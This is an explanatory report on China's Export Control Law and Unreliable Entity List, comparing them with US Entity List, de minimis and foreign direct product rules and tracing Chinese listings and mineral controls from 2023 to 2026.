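# China's Export Control Law and Unreliable Entity List: how they copy US tools and what they imply for AI chip controls

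## What are the Export Control Law and the Unreliable Entity List, and why did China write them?

China's Export Control Law and Unreliable Entity List, both from the autumn of 2020, let the Chinese government cut foreign companies off from trade with China. The Export Control Law, in force since 1 December 2020, is China's first unified law on exports of sensitive goods and technology. The Unreliable Entity List is a blacklist of foreign companies, organisations and individuals, who can be barred from trading with China, investing there or entering the country. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs the list and administers most of the law's civilian controls.

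Both resemble tools that the United States had by then used against Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. The idea that China wrote them in response to US pressure on Huawei is roughly right for the Unreliable Entity List and about half right for the Export Control Law. They come up in arguments about AI because the US has, since 7 October 2022, restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment to make them, and 2020 is the obvious precedent for anyone who worries that these controls will provoke retaliation.

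### The American originals

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US Commerce Department's rules on exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the purpose. Under the EAR, the Department keeps the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. The Department usually refuses that licence. It added Huawei and its affiliates to the list in May 2019. The restriction covered exports, re-exports and transfers of US-regulated goods, software and technology, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *China Publishes Draft Export Control Law* (2020).

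The EAR also cover transactions in which nothing is shipped from the United States. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product falls under US controls if more than a set share of its content is controlled American content, so a machine built in Germany with enough controlled American parts may need a US licence to go to China. The foreign direct product rule covers foreign-made goods produced with American technology. This matters a great deal for chips, because a factory in Taiwan may use American software and machines to make a processor with no American components. A "deemed export" happens inside the United States when someone discloses controlled technology to a foreign national, for example by showing controlled drawings to a Chinese engineer in California.

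### The Export Control Law

The National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) gives authority over export controls to departments of the State Council (China's cabinet) and of the Central Military Commission. MOFCOM is responsible for dual-use items. The law covers dual-use, military and nuclear items, and anything else related to national security and interests or to China's international obligations, including technical data.

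Exporters need a licence for goods on the control list. The authorities can also impose temporary controls on unlisted goods for up to two years before they must review them. With approval from the State Council, or from the State Council and the Military Commission together, they can ban an export entirely or only to a particular country, organisation or person. Exporters of unlisted goods also need a licence if they know, or should know, that the goods may endanger national security or interests, or may be used for terrorism or weapons of mass destruction.

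Article 18 adds a control list of foreign importers and end users who break their promises about end use, who "may endanger national security or interest", or who use controlled items for terrorism. Hogan Lovells, in *China makes key changes to Draft Export Control Law and seeks comments* (2020), likened the draft version to the American Entity List. A Chinese exporter who trades with a listed party without permission faces a fine of 10 to 20 times the illegal turnover if that turnover is at least 500,000 yuan, compared with 5 to 10 times for exporting without a license.

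On paper, the law applies well outside China. "Export" includes a Chinese citizen or company providing a controlled item to a foreigner, which Hogan Lovells compared to the American "deemed export". Article 45 covers re-exports, and Article 44 makes organisations and individuals abroad liable for violations that harm China's security and interests or obstruct its international obligations. Covington noted this reach in the near-final draft in *China's Draft Export Control Law Submitted for Second Review* (2020). The statute has no percentage test for Chinese content in foreign goods. The drafters removed one in 2019, and it returned only in later rules.

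Article 48 allows China to take countermeasures against a whole country or region that endangers China's security or interests by "abusing export control measures".

### The Unreliable Entity List

MOFCOM's *Provisions on the Unreliable Entity List* (2020) have fourteen articles. A "working mechanism" of central government departments, with its office at MOFCOM, decides who goes on the list. It can list an entity for endangering China's "national sovereignty, security or development interests". It can also list one for suspending normal transactions with a Chinese party, or discriminating against one, if this violates "normal market transaction principles" and seriously damages that party's rights.

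The second ground can apply to a company for obeying American law. In Beijing's view, a US supplier that stops shipping to Huawei because the Commerce Department requires a licence has suspended normal transactions. WilmerHale, in *China's MOFCOM Promulgated the Provisions on the Unreliable Entities List*, counted such firms among the direct targets, along with foreign organisations and officials who challenge China's position on Taiwan, Hong Kong or Xinjiang.

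The mechanism can restrict or ban a listed foreign party's imports from and exports to China, its investment there, and the entry of its staff or vehicles. It can also revoke work and residence permits, impose fines, and take "other necessary measures". Before listing a party, it normally announces an investigation, and the party can defend itself. It can skip the investigation if the facts are clear. It may also give a company a deadline to correct its conduct and hold off punishment until then. If the company complies and undoes the harm, the mechanism must remove it from the list. A Chinese firm that really needs to deal with a banned party can apply for permission.

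The Unreliable Entity List punishes conduct, so it can hit a company that buys nothing sensitive from China. The Congressional Research Service, in *China Issues New Export Control Law and Related Policies* (2020), found that the list's trade restrictions are similar to those of the US Entity List but that its grounds for listing are much broader. Those grounds rest on the National Security Law and the Foreign Trade Law, and legislators have since brought the Foreign Trade Law closer to the list's language. The first article of the revised law, in force from 1 March 2026, includes the aim of safeguarding sovereignty, security and development interests, which the 2022 version did not mention, according to a comparison chart by Wei in *Foreign Trade Law (Revision)* (2025).

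### From scattered rules to two new tools

China had export controls long before it had an export control law. The law firm Steptoe dates the first regulation, on nuclear materials, to 1987. MOFCOM's account starts in the 1990s, with separate rules for nuclear exports and nuclear-related dual-use items, followed in 2002 by rules on chemical, biological and missile items. These were mostly non-proliferation measures, and they ranked below statutes. In 2016 the State Council told MOFCOM to draft a single law. The ministry published a draft for comment on 16 June 2017, almost two years before the US added Huawei to its Entity List.

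In its drafting notes for the 2017 draft, *中华人民共和国出口管制法（草案征求意见稿）起草说明*, MOFCOM complained that the existing rules were old and low in legal rank, that officials lacked authority to investigate, and that some cases went unpunished as a result. It also cited treaty duties, terrorism and the protection of scarce strategic resources. The notes do not mention the United States, but the drafters had plainly consulted American practice. The draft included a version of the deemed export rule and a test based on the share of Chinese content in foreign goods. The law firm Covington described both in *China Releases Draft Export Control Law for Public Comment* (2017).

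The Unreliable Entity List has no comparable earlier history. Caixin's *China to Create Blacklist of ‘Unreliable’ Foreign Firms, Individuals* (2019) reports that Google and Qualcomm began cutting off supplies to Huawei soon after the US listing. On 31 May 2019, MOFCOM spokesman Gao Feng announced a list for foreign firms that "blockade or stop supplying Chinese companies for non-commercial reasons". Steptoe observed in a separate alert that the ministry's language closely echoed the Commerce Department's press statements on some Entity List designations.

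Chinese officials have never accepted that the list was aimed at the United States. China Daily's *Ministry* (2019) reports that Gao said on 6 June 2019 that the list was not specific to any sector, company or individual, drew on international practice, and would appear shortly. MOFCOM published the provisions fifteen months later, on 19 September 2020, the day after the US Commerce Department moved to restrict the Chinese-owned apps TikTok and WeChat in the United States. Asked whether this was retaliation, the ministry again denied having any particular country or entity in mind and said the aim was a better business environment.

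The TikTok action may well explain why the provisions came out on a Saturday in September, but it cannot explain why they exist. MOFCOM had announced the list more than a year earlier, and in May 2020 the State Council had named its full implementation as a legislative priority, according to Morrison Foerster's *China’s “Unreliable Entity List” Creates New Countervailing Risks for Companies*. Huawei is a more plausible explanation. On the day of the 2019 announcement, MOFCOM described the list as a response to discriminatory measures by foreign entities against Chinese companies, as CGTN's *MOFCOM* (2019) reported, and Huawei was a very conspicuous case that month. The denial is true in the narrow sense that the provisions name no country, but it is hard to believe as an account of motive. Even so, MOFCOM put no company on the list until 2023.

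### The clause that came and went

The Export Control Law took longer. NPC Observer's legislative record, *Export Control Law of the People’s Republic of China*, shows that the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress reviewed the law in three readings, in December 2019, June 2020 and October 2020, and adopted it on 17 October. Over those drafts, the retaliation clause was added, removed and then restored.

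The 2017 draft of the Export Control Law already contained a retaliation clause. Under Article 9 of that draft, in MOFCOM's *Circular of the Ministry of Commerce on Seeking Comments* (2017), China could take "corresponding measures" against any country that took discriminatory export control measures against it. Article 9 of the 2024 draft revision of the Foreign Trade Law, *中华人民共和国对外贸易法（修订草案征求意见稿）* (2024), has nearly the same sentence for trade in general, so the wording is not unique to export controls. US and EU export control law had no equivalent, however, and the clause "caused a stir" among foreign business groups, according to Bermingham, in *Trade war clues sought in China's 'ambiguous' new export control law*.

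The draft of 28 December 2019 left the clause out. The two governments had just announced their "Phase One" trade deal, and Hogan Lovells took the omission as an effort to play down tensions with Washington. Frank Pan, a Shanghai trade lawyer whom Bermingham interviewed, also thought the government had removed the clause deliberately, "to reduce the level of hostility". MOFCOM may instead have been responding to foreign investors. The US-China Business Council (2020), a lobby for more than 220 companies, welcomed the deletion as one of several changes that met its members' earlier concerns.

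The clause was still missing from the second draft, published in early July 2020. It had returned by 13 October, according to Xinhua's *Draft law on export control emphasizes national security, interests* (2020), which describes it in the text submitted for the third reading. The Japanese export-control association CISTEC compared the July draft with the final law line by line, and its *《中華人民共和国輸出管理法》公布条文（2020.10.17）と全人代常務委第2次草案（2020.7.3）対比表* (2020) labels Article 48 a revival of the old Article 9. However, the trigger changed from discrimination against China in the 2017 version to abuse of export controls that endangers China's security or interests in the 2020 version. Translations of the response also differ. The official English has "counter measures", while the Congressional Research Service has "reciprocal measures" and CISTEC's Japanese likewise conveys measures of an equal kind.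 The latter two suggest something closer to matching the other country's measures than to open-ended reprisal.

The timing fits the Washington explanation better than the investor one. Foreign companies had no more reason to like the clause in October than in January, but relations with the United States had worsened. In the three and a half months in which the clause returned, the United States acted against TikTok and WeChat, and China issued the Unreliable Entity List provisions and new controls on technologies such as the algorithms behind social media apps. The Congressional Research Service thought those controls might be an attempt to influence the terms of any deal over TikTok. CISTEC's table shows that in the same months "national security" became "national security and interests" in the licensing criteria and the grounds for blacklisting, and moved ahead of international obligations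 in the licensing criteria. The 2017 draft had referred to "development interests", and the Business Council had applauded their removal from both tests. So the tests were narrowed when the retaliation clause was removed and widened again when it returned.

Article 48 probably adds little legal power. Article 10 already allows a ban on exports to a particular country, and Pan pointed out in January 2020, after the retaliation clause was removed, that China could still impose controls on national security grounds. But Article 48 does state publicly that China will treat foreign export controls as grounds for its own.

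### How far Huawei explains the law

MOFCOM began drafting the Export Control Law in 2016, so the law cannot be purely a response to the Huawei listing in May 2019. Even its retaliation clause predates that listing by nearly two years. In *China tightens export rules for sensitive tech*, Julien Chaisse, a law professor in Hong Kong, told Leng that China was filling a gap, since virtually all major economies already had such a framework.

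Still, the date of the first draft does not rule out US controls as a motive for the law. The official explanatory note of December 2019, quoted by Steptoe, said the law was meant partly to correct "asymmetry or imbalance with other countries" in the scope and means of export control. The 2017 notes do not mention such an imbalance. In January 2020, WilmerHale concluded that China wanted the law at least partly as statutory authority to counter US controls, even though the draft it reviewed had no retaliation clause. The bill was also less advanced before the US listed Huawei than some accounts imply. The Congressional Research Service says the State Council presented it to the legislature in June 2017, but NPC Observer records only a public consultation that summer. The bill's first reading came seven months after the listing.

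Nine days after China adopted the law, the Congressional Research Service gave weight to both motives. It judged that the law fulfilled a longstanding aim of bringing scattered ministry rules into one national framework, and that several provisions new to the final text, including one on retaliation, appeared to be a counterweight to American controls. It expected Beijing to look for leverage where China held a niche advantage in technology supply chains, and warned that this could backfire by making China a riskier place to do business and speeding up the separation of the Chinese and American technology industries.

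## How closely do they copy the American rules?

Most of the mechanisms in the Export Control Law have an American model. Freshfields' *China publishes Export Control Law and establishes a unified export control regime* (2020) described them as resembling "certain aspects of the US export control regime", and the legal texts support this. But the Chinese versions tend to be looser than the originals, and their names are misleading. The control list of importers and end users under Article 18 of the Export Control Law is a closer copy of the US Entity List than the Unreliable Entity List is.

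The table compares six articles of the law with their nearest equivalents in the EAR. It uses the translation in China Justice Observer's *Export Control Law of China (2020)* (2020). The American rules are from *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls. That document gives the rules as of April 2026.

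| Chinese article | What it does | Nearest American rule | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Treats supplying a controlled item to a foreigner as an export | Deemed export | The US rule covers only technology and source code |
| 9 | Allows temporary controls on unlisted items for up to two years | Temporary "0Y521" classifications | The US category holds items that await a permanent classification |
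| 12 | Requires licences for unlisted items that pose certain risks | End-use controls and individual notices from BIS | The Chinese risks include any danger to "national security or interest" |
| 18 | Creates a control list of foreign importers and end users | Entity List | The Chinese list blocks controlled items only |
| 44 | Makes people and companies abroad liable for violations | Jurisdiction over US-origin items anywhere and some foreign-made goods | The EAR specify which goods they cover |
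| 48 | Allows countermeasures against countries that abuse export controls | None | No equivalent in the EAR |

### Article by article

The American deemed export rule covers only technology and source code, so handing a foreigner in the United States a finished machine is not an export until the machine leaves the country. Article 2 of the Chinese law has no such limit. Zhao, Kang and Yin (2020), in *China's New Export Control Law*, read it as covering every kind of controlled item, and as applying outside China too if a Chinese party supplies a foreign one. On that reading, a Shanghai company exports a controlled instrument when it lends it to a visiting German engineer. Steptoe, however, wrote that the exact meaning of the same wording in the 2019 draft remained unclear.

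In October 2025, MOFCOM gave some idea of what the article could mean when it announced controls on rare-earth technologies. According to the law firm Pillsbury, MOFCOM counted teaching, joint research, hiring and consulting as ways of exporting the technology, whether inside or outside China. China suspended the controls in early November.

Temporary controls under Article 9 can last up to six years, because the 2024 Dual-Use Regulations allow two extensions of up to two years each. These State Council rules have implemented the law for dual-use items since 1 December 2024. The text is in *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

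Article 12 requires licences for risky unlisted goods, and the EAR have a rough counterpart. They name specific dangers, such as nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons, and restrict support for them. They also let BIS notify an individual company that a foreign-made item needs a licence. Article 12 extends to danger to "national security or interest" but defines neither, so exporters have much less guidance.

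Article 44, on liability abroad, does not specify which goods or transactions it covers. The EAR explicitly cover everything in the United States, all US-origin items wherever they are, and several classes of foreign-made goods. This was probably the largest gap between the two systems until China issued the 2024 regulations.

China has both copied American inspections and tried to block them. US officials carry out checks abroad before BIS grants a licence and after the goods arrive. Under the 2024 regulations, a Chinese company that receives a foreign government's request for such a visit must report it to MOFCOM and cannot agree without MOFCOM's consent. Companies that break this rule can be fined up to 3 million yuan. MOFCOM can also put foreign buyers on a watchlist if they fail to cooperate with its own checks. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing who sits on a MOFCOM advisory panel,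 likened this to the US Unverified List, which names foreign parties that BIS could not verify. His October 2025 article appears in English in *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, in the newsletter Geopolitechs. At that point MOFCOM had not published any names from the watchlist.

### The two Chinese lists

The control list under Article 18 works much like the Entity List. The government names a foreign buyer, and exporters must stop supplying it unless they get permission. The Chinese list is weaker in one important respect: it blocks only controlled items, so a listed American drone maker could still buy office furniture from China. The Entity List can also block goods that appear on no control list. For Huawei and some other companies, it extends to foreign goods made with specified US technology, even ordinary ones.

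The Unreliable Entity List works more like economic sanctions than export controls. DLA Piper (2020) saw it as China's counterpart to foreign sanctions regimes, and the Export Control Law as its counterpart to foreign export controls. The US Entity List limits what a foreign company can buy. The Unreliable Entity List can also stop a company from selling to China, investing there or sending its staff. For a firm that buys little from China but sells a lot there, the ban on sales does the most harm.

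China also uses its two lists to punish different conduct. Zhao and colleagues wrote that the control list mainly concerns buyers who break the rules on end users and end uses, while the Unreliable Entity List generally concerns foreign companies that cut off Chinese ones or discriminate against them. The Unreliable Entity List is therefore partly a response to the US Entity List.

A supplier facing conflicting US and Chinese rules gets little help from either side. Under the EAR, complying with a foreign law does not excuse anyone from complying with US rules. MOFCOM's provisions require officials to consider whether the company acted in line with "internationally accepted economic and trade rules". That phrase is unlikely to protect a firm that obeyed a unilateral US control, because the same provisions declare China's opposition to "unilateralism".

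For the first few years, the Chinese threat to such suppliers was mostly theoretical. *China's MOFCOM*, from Geopolitechs, says China had generally tolerated companies that cut ties with Chinese partners under foreign pressure. It also translates questions and answers that the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) published in October 2024, in which the ministry restated that cutting off Chinese firms was a ground for listing.

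The penalties for third parties differ too. A Chinese exporter that deals with a company on the control list faces heavy fines under the Export Control Law. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues found it unclear what would happen to someone who dealt with a company on the Unreliable Entity List. The 2024 regulations may have narrowed the gap between the lists. They let MOFCOM put a buyer on the control list if the buyer endangers national security and interests and other Chinese authorities have already restricted dealings with it. Being on the Unreliable Entity List would seem to meet the second condition.

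### How China's controls came to reach foreign-made goods

The test of Chinese content that drafters dropped from the Export Control Law in 2019 returned in Article 49 of the 2024 Dual-Use Regulations. Under that article, MOFCOM may require people outside mainland China to follow the regulations when they transfer any of the following to specific countries, organisations or individuals:

- dual-use items made abroad that contain specific Chinese dual-use items, which corresponds to the de minimis rule
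- dual-use items made abroad with specific Chinese technologies or other Chinese dual-use items, which corresponds to the foreign direct product rule
- specific dual-use items that come from China, which corresponds to US control of American goods wherever they are.

The American rules apply to every transaction that meets their conditions. Article 49 says only that MOFCOM "may" apply its controls, so it has no effect until the ministry picks the goods and the destinations. *China's New Export Control Regulations* (Geopolitechs, 2024) interprets this vagueness as deliberate, because it gives the government legal authority and leaves it free to choose when to act. The newsletter's example is an electric-car battery made in Mexico with Chinese graphite. China already controlled graphite, so MOFCOM could now extend its controls to the battery.

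MOFCOM first applied the article to foreign-made goods in Announcement 61, on 9 October 2025 (full text in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61*, 2025). The announcement covered certain rare-earth magnets, parts and modules containing them, and sputtering targets, which are blocks of material used to deposit thin films on chips and other products. A company outside China would need a Chinese licence to send these goods to a third country if listed Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of the product's value, if the maker had used Chinese technology for mining, smelting, magnet-making or recycling rare earths, or if the goods came from China.

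### A worked example

Suppose a German company makes a $10,000 motor assembly containing a neodymium magnet with some dysprosium, a rare earth that helps magnets keep their strength when hot. Under Announcement 61, the company would need a licence from MOFCOM to ship the assembly to Japan if the listed Chinese rare earths in it were worth $10.

Under the American rule, BIS tells exporters to divide the value of the controlled US content by the value of the whole product. The usual threshold is 25 percent, and content of exactly 25 percent is exempt, so the assembly would come under US control only if its controlled American content was worth more than $2,500. For embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, the threshold is 10 percent, or $1,000. The Chinese threshold is 1/250 of the usual American one.

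However, the Chinese threshold applied to a short list of products, while the American one applies to foreign goods in general. It is somewhat unclear what the Chinese list covered, because the annex to Announcement 61 names magnets, targets, and "parts, components, and modules", but the model declaration that sellers had to pass down the supply chain seems to also include finished products.

The US also has zero-percent thresholds for particular items, including some encryption technology, products with American military components, and chipmaking equipment. Under the EAR, the 25 percent rule still applies to most other goods bound for China. Cui overstates the American rules in claiming, in Geopolitechs' translation, that Washington imposed a zero-percent threshold specifically for China in October 2022, covering any item with even a trace of controlled American technology.

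Cui has a point about chipmaking equipment. Certain machines bound for China come under US control if they contain a single American chip of a controlled type, unless an exclusion applies. A $5 chip in a $10 million machine is enough, whereas Announcement 61's 0.1 percent threshold would be $10,000 for that machine. BIS also sets a zero threshold for some lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, but waives it if the exporting country controls the machines itself. Japan has done so since July 2023 and the Netherlands since September 2024. Announcement 61 had no similar exemption for countries with their own controls.

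China's technology test was much narrower than the American foreign direct product rule because it covered only rare-earth technologies. The American rules cover a long list of chip, computing and telecoms technologies. They also apply to goods from a foreign factory if a piece of its essential equipment is itself a product of such technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so the US can apply this second test to chips from almost all of them.

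### Two "firsts" and a rule that barely applied

MOFCOM had already asserted power over foreigners in December 2024, when it banned exports of dual-use items to US military users and warned that anyone in any country who passed Chinese-origin items to Americans in breach of its rules would face legal liability. The ban on US military users was still in force in late November 2026, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The December 2024 rules covered the resale of goods from China, and Announcement 61 added goods made in other countries. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* described the announcement as the first time China had imposed extraterritorial controls on certain foreign-made goods.

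Announcement 61 also introduced a 50 percent rule, ten days after the US published its own. The American affiliates rule extends Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by one or more listed parties, with their stakes added together. Under the Chinese rule, MOFCOM would normally refuse licences for subsidiaries at least half owned by a company on its control list or watchlist. The Chinese rule applied only to the goods in Announcement 61. Jones Day noted that it did not, in theory, cover subsidiaries of companies on the Unreliable Entity List, though they might still face strict scrutiny.

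Announcement 61's third test, for Chinese-origin goods, took effect immediately, but its two tests for foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025. China suspended the whole announcement on 7 November and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. China has therefore written its own de minimis and direct product rules but has not yet enforced either under Announcement 61. The United States suspended its affiliates rule at about the same time, until 9 November 2026.

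### Scale

In October 2025 the Chinese system was still far smaller than the American one. By Cui's count, China's control list had 82 entities, 74 American and 8 Taiwanese. China had already lifted its measures against 12 of the American entities and suspended them for another 16, which left 54 entities on the list under full restrictions. The US Entity List had about 1,100 entities in mainland China alone. China controlled just over 900 items, and the US more than 3,000. So even with similar ownership rules, the American rule would affect the subsidiaries of many more companies.

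Cui also argues that China's controls discriminate less, because the EAR sort countries into groups and place China in several restrictive ones, while China has no such groups. This is true of the general framework, but the Export Control Law lets officials rate countries by risk and ban exports to any one of them, and the December 2024 measures singled out the United States.

The counts leave out the Unreliable Entity List, and they measure how widely each country has used its controls, not how much damage the controls can do. A single item can matter more than hundreds of others if buyers cannot get it elsewhere. The newsletter Geopolitechs argued in 2024 that American controls depend on a technological lead that is hard to close quickly, while China's depend on its dominance of certain stages of production, which other countries could rebuild over time. It warned that the new rules might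 encourage them to do so, since foreign companies would worry that using Chinese minerals or equipment could bring their own products under Chinese controls.

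## When has China used them, and in answer to what?

China hardly used either tool before 2023. It has used both heavily since the end of 2024, usually within days of a US action. The Unreliable Entity List has mostly hit American arms makers that had little business in China to lose. The Export Control Law has done much more damage, because foreign factories cannot easily replace some of the minerals that China supplies.

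The table gives the main steps. Its entries on the Unreliable Entity List up to March 2025 come from a dataset of Chinese economic measures compiled in *China's New Economic Weapons* (Medeiros and Polk 2025). The first column gives the trigger, which is the event China named or, where it named none, a likely event close in time, so this column is partly guesswork. For the tariffs of February and March 2025, the count starts on the day they took effect.

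| Trigger | Chinese step | Legal basis | Days between | China's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US arms sales to Taiwan | 16 February 2023: Lockheed Martin and Raytheon Missiles & Defense listed | Unreliable Entity List | No single trigger date | Arms sales to Taiwan |
| Dutch controls on chipmaking machines, 30 June 2023 | 3 July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium | Export Control Law | 3 | National security and interests |
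| Tighter US chip controls, 17 October 2023 | 20 October 2023: licences for graphite | Export Control Law | 3 | National security and interests |
| Inauguration of Taiwan's president Lai Ching-te, 20 May 2024 | 20 May 2024: three US arms makers listed | Unreliable Entity List | 0 | Arms sales to Taiwan |
| None clear | 15 August 2024: licences for antimony | Export Control Law | – | National security and interests |
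| Tighter US chip controls, 2 December 2024 | 3 December 2024: ban on sending several minerals to the US, and any dual-use item to its military | Export Control Law | 1 | National security, non-proliferation |
| None clear | 2 January 2025: 10 US firms on the Unreliable Entity List, 28 on the control list | Both | – | Arms sales to Taiwan (for the 10) |
| US rule on AI chip exports, 13 January 2025 | Mid-January 2025: 11 US arms firms listed | Unreliable Entity List | 1 or more | Arms sales to Taiwan |
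| First extra US tariff of 10 percent, 4 February 2025 | 4 February 2025: PVH and Illumina listed; licences for five minerals | Both | 0 | Discrimination against Chinese firms (for the two companies) |
| Second extra US tariff of 10 percent, 4 March 2025 | 4 March 2025: 10 US firms on the Unreliable Entity List, 15 on the control list | Both | 0 | Unspecified (for the 10) |
| US "reciprocal" tariffs, 2 April 2025 | 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths; 11 US firms on the Unreliable Entity List, 16 on the control list | Both | 2 | National security, non-proliferation (for the minerals) |
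| US affiliates rule, 29 September 2025 | 9 October 2025: wide package on rare earths, batteries and diamonds; 14 entities listed | Both | 10 | National security and interests |
| Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan, November 2025 | January 2026: ban on dual-use exports for military use in Japan | Export Control Law | About 60 | National security and interests |
| Pentagon adds 65 firms to its list of Chinese military companies, June 2026 | 22 June 2026: 10 US firms on the control list | Export Control Law | 21 at most | National security, non-proliferation |
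| None named in the announcement | 24 July 2026: 14 EU entities on the control list | Export Control Law | – | National security, non-proliferation |

The last column does not reliably show why China acted. When MOFCOM acted against the ten American firms in June 2026, its formal notice cited national security and non-proliferation. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson then said the measure followed Washington's "wrongful act" of adding Chinese firms to the Pentagon list.

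### Who is on the Unreliable Entity List

Less than a day after MOFCOM announced the list in May 2019, state media reported an investigation into FedEx, which had allegedly diverted Huawei parcels to the United States. FedEx was never listed, probably because the list did not yet work in practice, according to Medeiros and Polk. China listed its first companies almost four years later, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon's missile unit. It banned them from doing business in the country, barred their executives, and fined each company twice the value of its arms contracts with Taiwan since the list came into force. Neither had any business in mainland China, so it is hard to see how China could collect the fines.

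By March 2025 the Unreliable Entity List had 38 companies on it, all American. Medeiros and Polk report that 95 percent were in the arms trade with Taiwan. The two exceptions were PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, and Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines. The 95 percent figure describes what the companies do, not the reasons China gave for listing them. In the dataset, China cited arms sales to Taiwan in 26 cases and gave no specific reason for the ten firms it listed on 4 March 2025.

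Since 2024, the timing of China's listings has often had little to do with Taiwan. Medeiros and Polk connect the January 2025 listings to the Biden administration's last technology restrictions, including new controls on AI chips, and the February and March listings to President Trump's tariffs. The tariff link is hard to doubt, but the January link is weaker because China listed the first ten firms 11 days before the US published its main AI chip rule of that month. Those listings may have been a late response to the US chip controls of 2 December 2024.

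None of the 38 was listed for cutting off Huawei, although that kind of conduct seems to have prompted the list. PVH came closest, having stopped using cotton from Xinjiang to comply with an American law against forced labour. MOFCOM opened an investigation into PVH in September 2024 and listed it more than four months later, on the day the first new tariff took effect. Illumina had reportedly lobbied Congress to include its Chinese competitors in a bill that would shut them out of parts of the American market.

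Most of these listings did little harm to their targets. China listed Boeing's defence arm and Raytheon, but did not list Boeing's airliner business or Raytheon's commercial sister companies. In May 2024 it publicly warned Caplugs, an American parts supplier with factories in Shanghai and Hangzhou, for passing Chinese goods to Lockheed and Raytheon, but did not punish the company. PVH did have business in China to lose, but China announced no specific penalty when it listed the company.

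Illumina was the clearest exception. From 4 March 2025, China barred it from exporting sequencing machines to the country. Medeiros and Polk count this among the symbolic measures because the ban did not affect Illumina's operations inside China. That seems to understate the ban, since Illumina makes its money from sequencing machines.

The list grew much faster after that. China added at least 76 entities in 2025, according to Just Security's *Asia’s Administrative Arms Race*, which uses data from WilmerHale. It had listed five before then. The 14 additions of 9 October 2025 were mostly American defence and intelligence firms, but they also included TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart and had analysed Huawei's. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2025) notes that the October measures prohibited transfers of data and information between the listed entities and anyone in China,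 as well as trade and new investment. The ban on data probably harms TechInsights most, because the company sells technical information.

### Minerals

The mineral controls started in 2023. China announced controls on gallium and germanium, which go into chips and optical equipment, three days after the Netherlands placed new restrictions on China's chip industry. It announced controls on graphite, which goes into batteries, three days after new US restrictions on the industry. At first, China only required licences, and exporters had about a month to prepare.

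In December 2024, China moved from requiring licences to generally banning exports to the US of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials (such as industrial diamonds). It also promised stricter checks on graphite. Medeiros and Polk found that around this time MOFCOM also stopped giving exporters a month's notice of new controls and began enforcing them at once. The February 2025 licence requirements, for 25 products related to tungsten, indium, bismuth, tellurium and molybdenum, took effect immediately.

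Medeiros and Polk see a shift from retaliation towards long-term control of supply chains, and cite the February licence requirements as an example because they applied to every country. This is weak evidence of a shift, because the 2023 requirements for gallium, germanium and graphite also applied to every country, though the December 2024 ban did not. The February requirements also came on the same day as a US tariff, which is consistent with retaliation.

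The evidence better supports a mix of motives. In a study funded by the Dutch foreign ministry, Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues judge that the main purpose of China's export control system is deterrence and coercion in economic warfare, with industrial policy as a secondary benefit.

The controls of 4 April 2025, which required licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them, did the most harm. Just Security reports that exports of rare-earth magnets to Japan and South Korea fell by more than 90 percent between March and May, though neither country had imposed the tariffs China was responding to. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May because it had run short of magnets, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift hatchback. Exports began to recover in June, so the 90 percent figure reflects the shortage near its worst.

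The April measure was a licensing requirement, although *From “Apprentice” to Practitioner* (2026), from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, describes it as a ban. That makes the size of the drop more striking. Slow approvals were enough to stop production lines because manufacturers had few other suppliers. The paper cites International Energy Agency estimates that China refines about 91 percent of the world's magnet rare earths and makes 94 percent of permanent magnets.

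### The package of October 2025

The measures of 9 October 2025 were much wider. Besides Announcement 61's rules on foreign-made goods, China announced controls on five more rare earths, equipment and technology for processing rare earths, advanced lithium batteries, graphite anodes, and industrial diamonds.

Most of this package never came into force. According to Crowell & Moring, the controls on the additional rare earths, the batteries and the diamonds were due to start on 8 November. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and on 7 November China suspended the package for a year. It therefore has no measured effect on trade comparable to that of the April controls, and any damage came from companies preparing for rules that did not take effect.

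### Japan, the Pentagon list and Europe

China still used its export controls against other countries after its truce with Washington. In November 2025, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, spoke about mobilising if China attacked Taiwan. In January 2026, MOFCOM banned dual-use exports for military use in Japan and signalled stricter licensing of rare earths. Just Security warned that the restrictions could cost Japan billions of dollars in lost production, but only if China kept them in place and enforced them strictly.

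China put 20 Japanese entities on its control list in February 2026 and another 20 on 29 June, RSIS reports. In February it also added 20 to its watchlist, including the carmaker Subaru. MOFCOM defended the February measures as a way to curb Japan's "remilitarization", according to Global Times. Chinese authorities have also held two Japanese nationals in the port city of Dalian since May on suspicion of smuggling rare earths. The risk-data company Kharon calls this one of the first known cases of China detaining a foreigner over its export control rules.

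In June 2026, China took measures against American firms in response to an update of the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. MOFCOM put ten companies on the control list, and the Finance Ministry barred 46 US defence contractors from Chinese government procurement. The Pentagon has published its list since 2021, and Kharon notes that no earlier update had led to formal trade measures from Beijing.

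Again, most of the targets had little business in China. But two of the ten were MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to build an American supply of rare earths. MOFCOM forbade anyone, in any country, to give them dual-use items of Chinese origin. How much the ban hurts them depends on how much controlled Chinese equipment and material they still need. The ban fits the industrial motive that Qiao-Franco and colleagues describe, since the two companies hope to compete with a Chinese near-monopoly.

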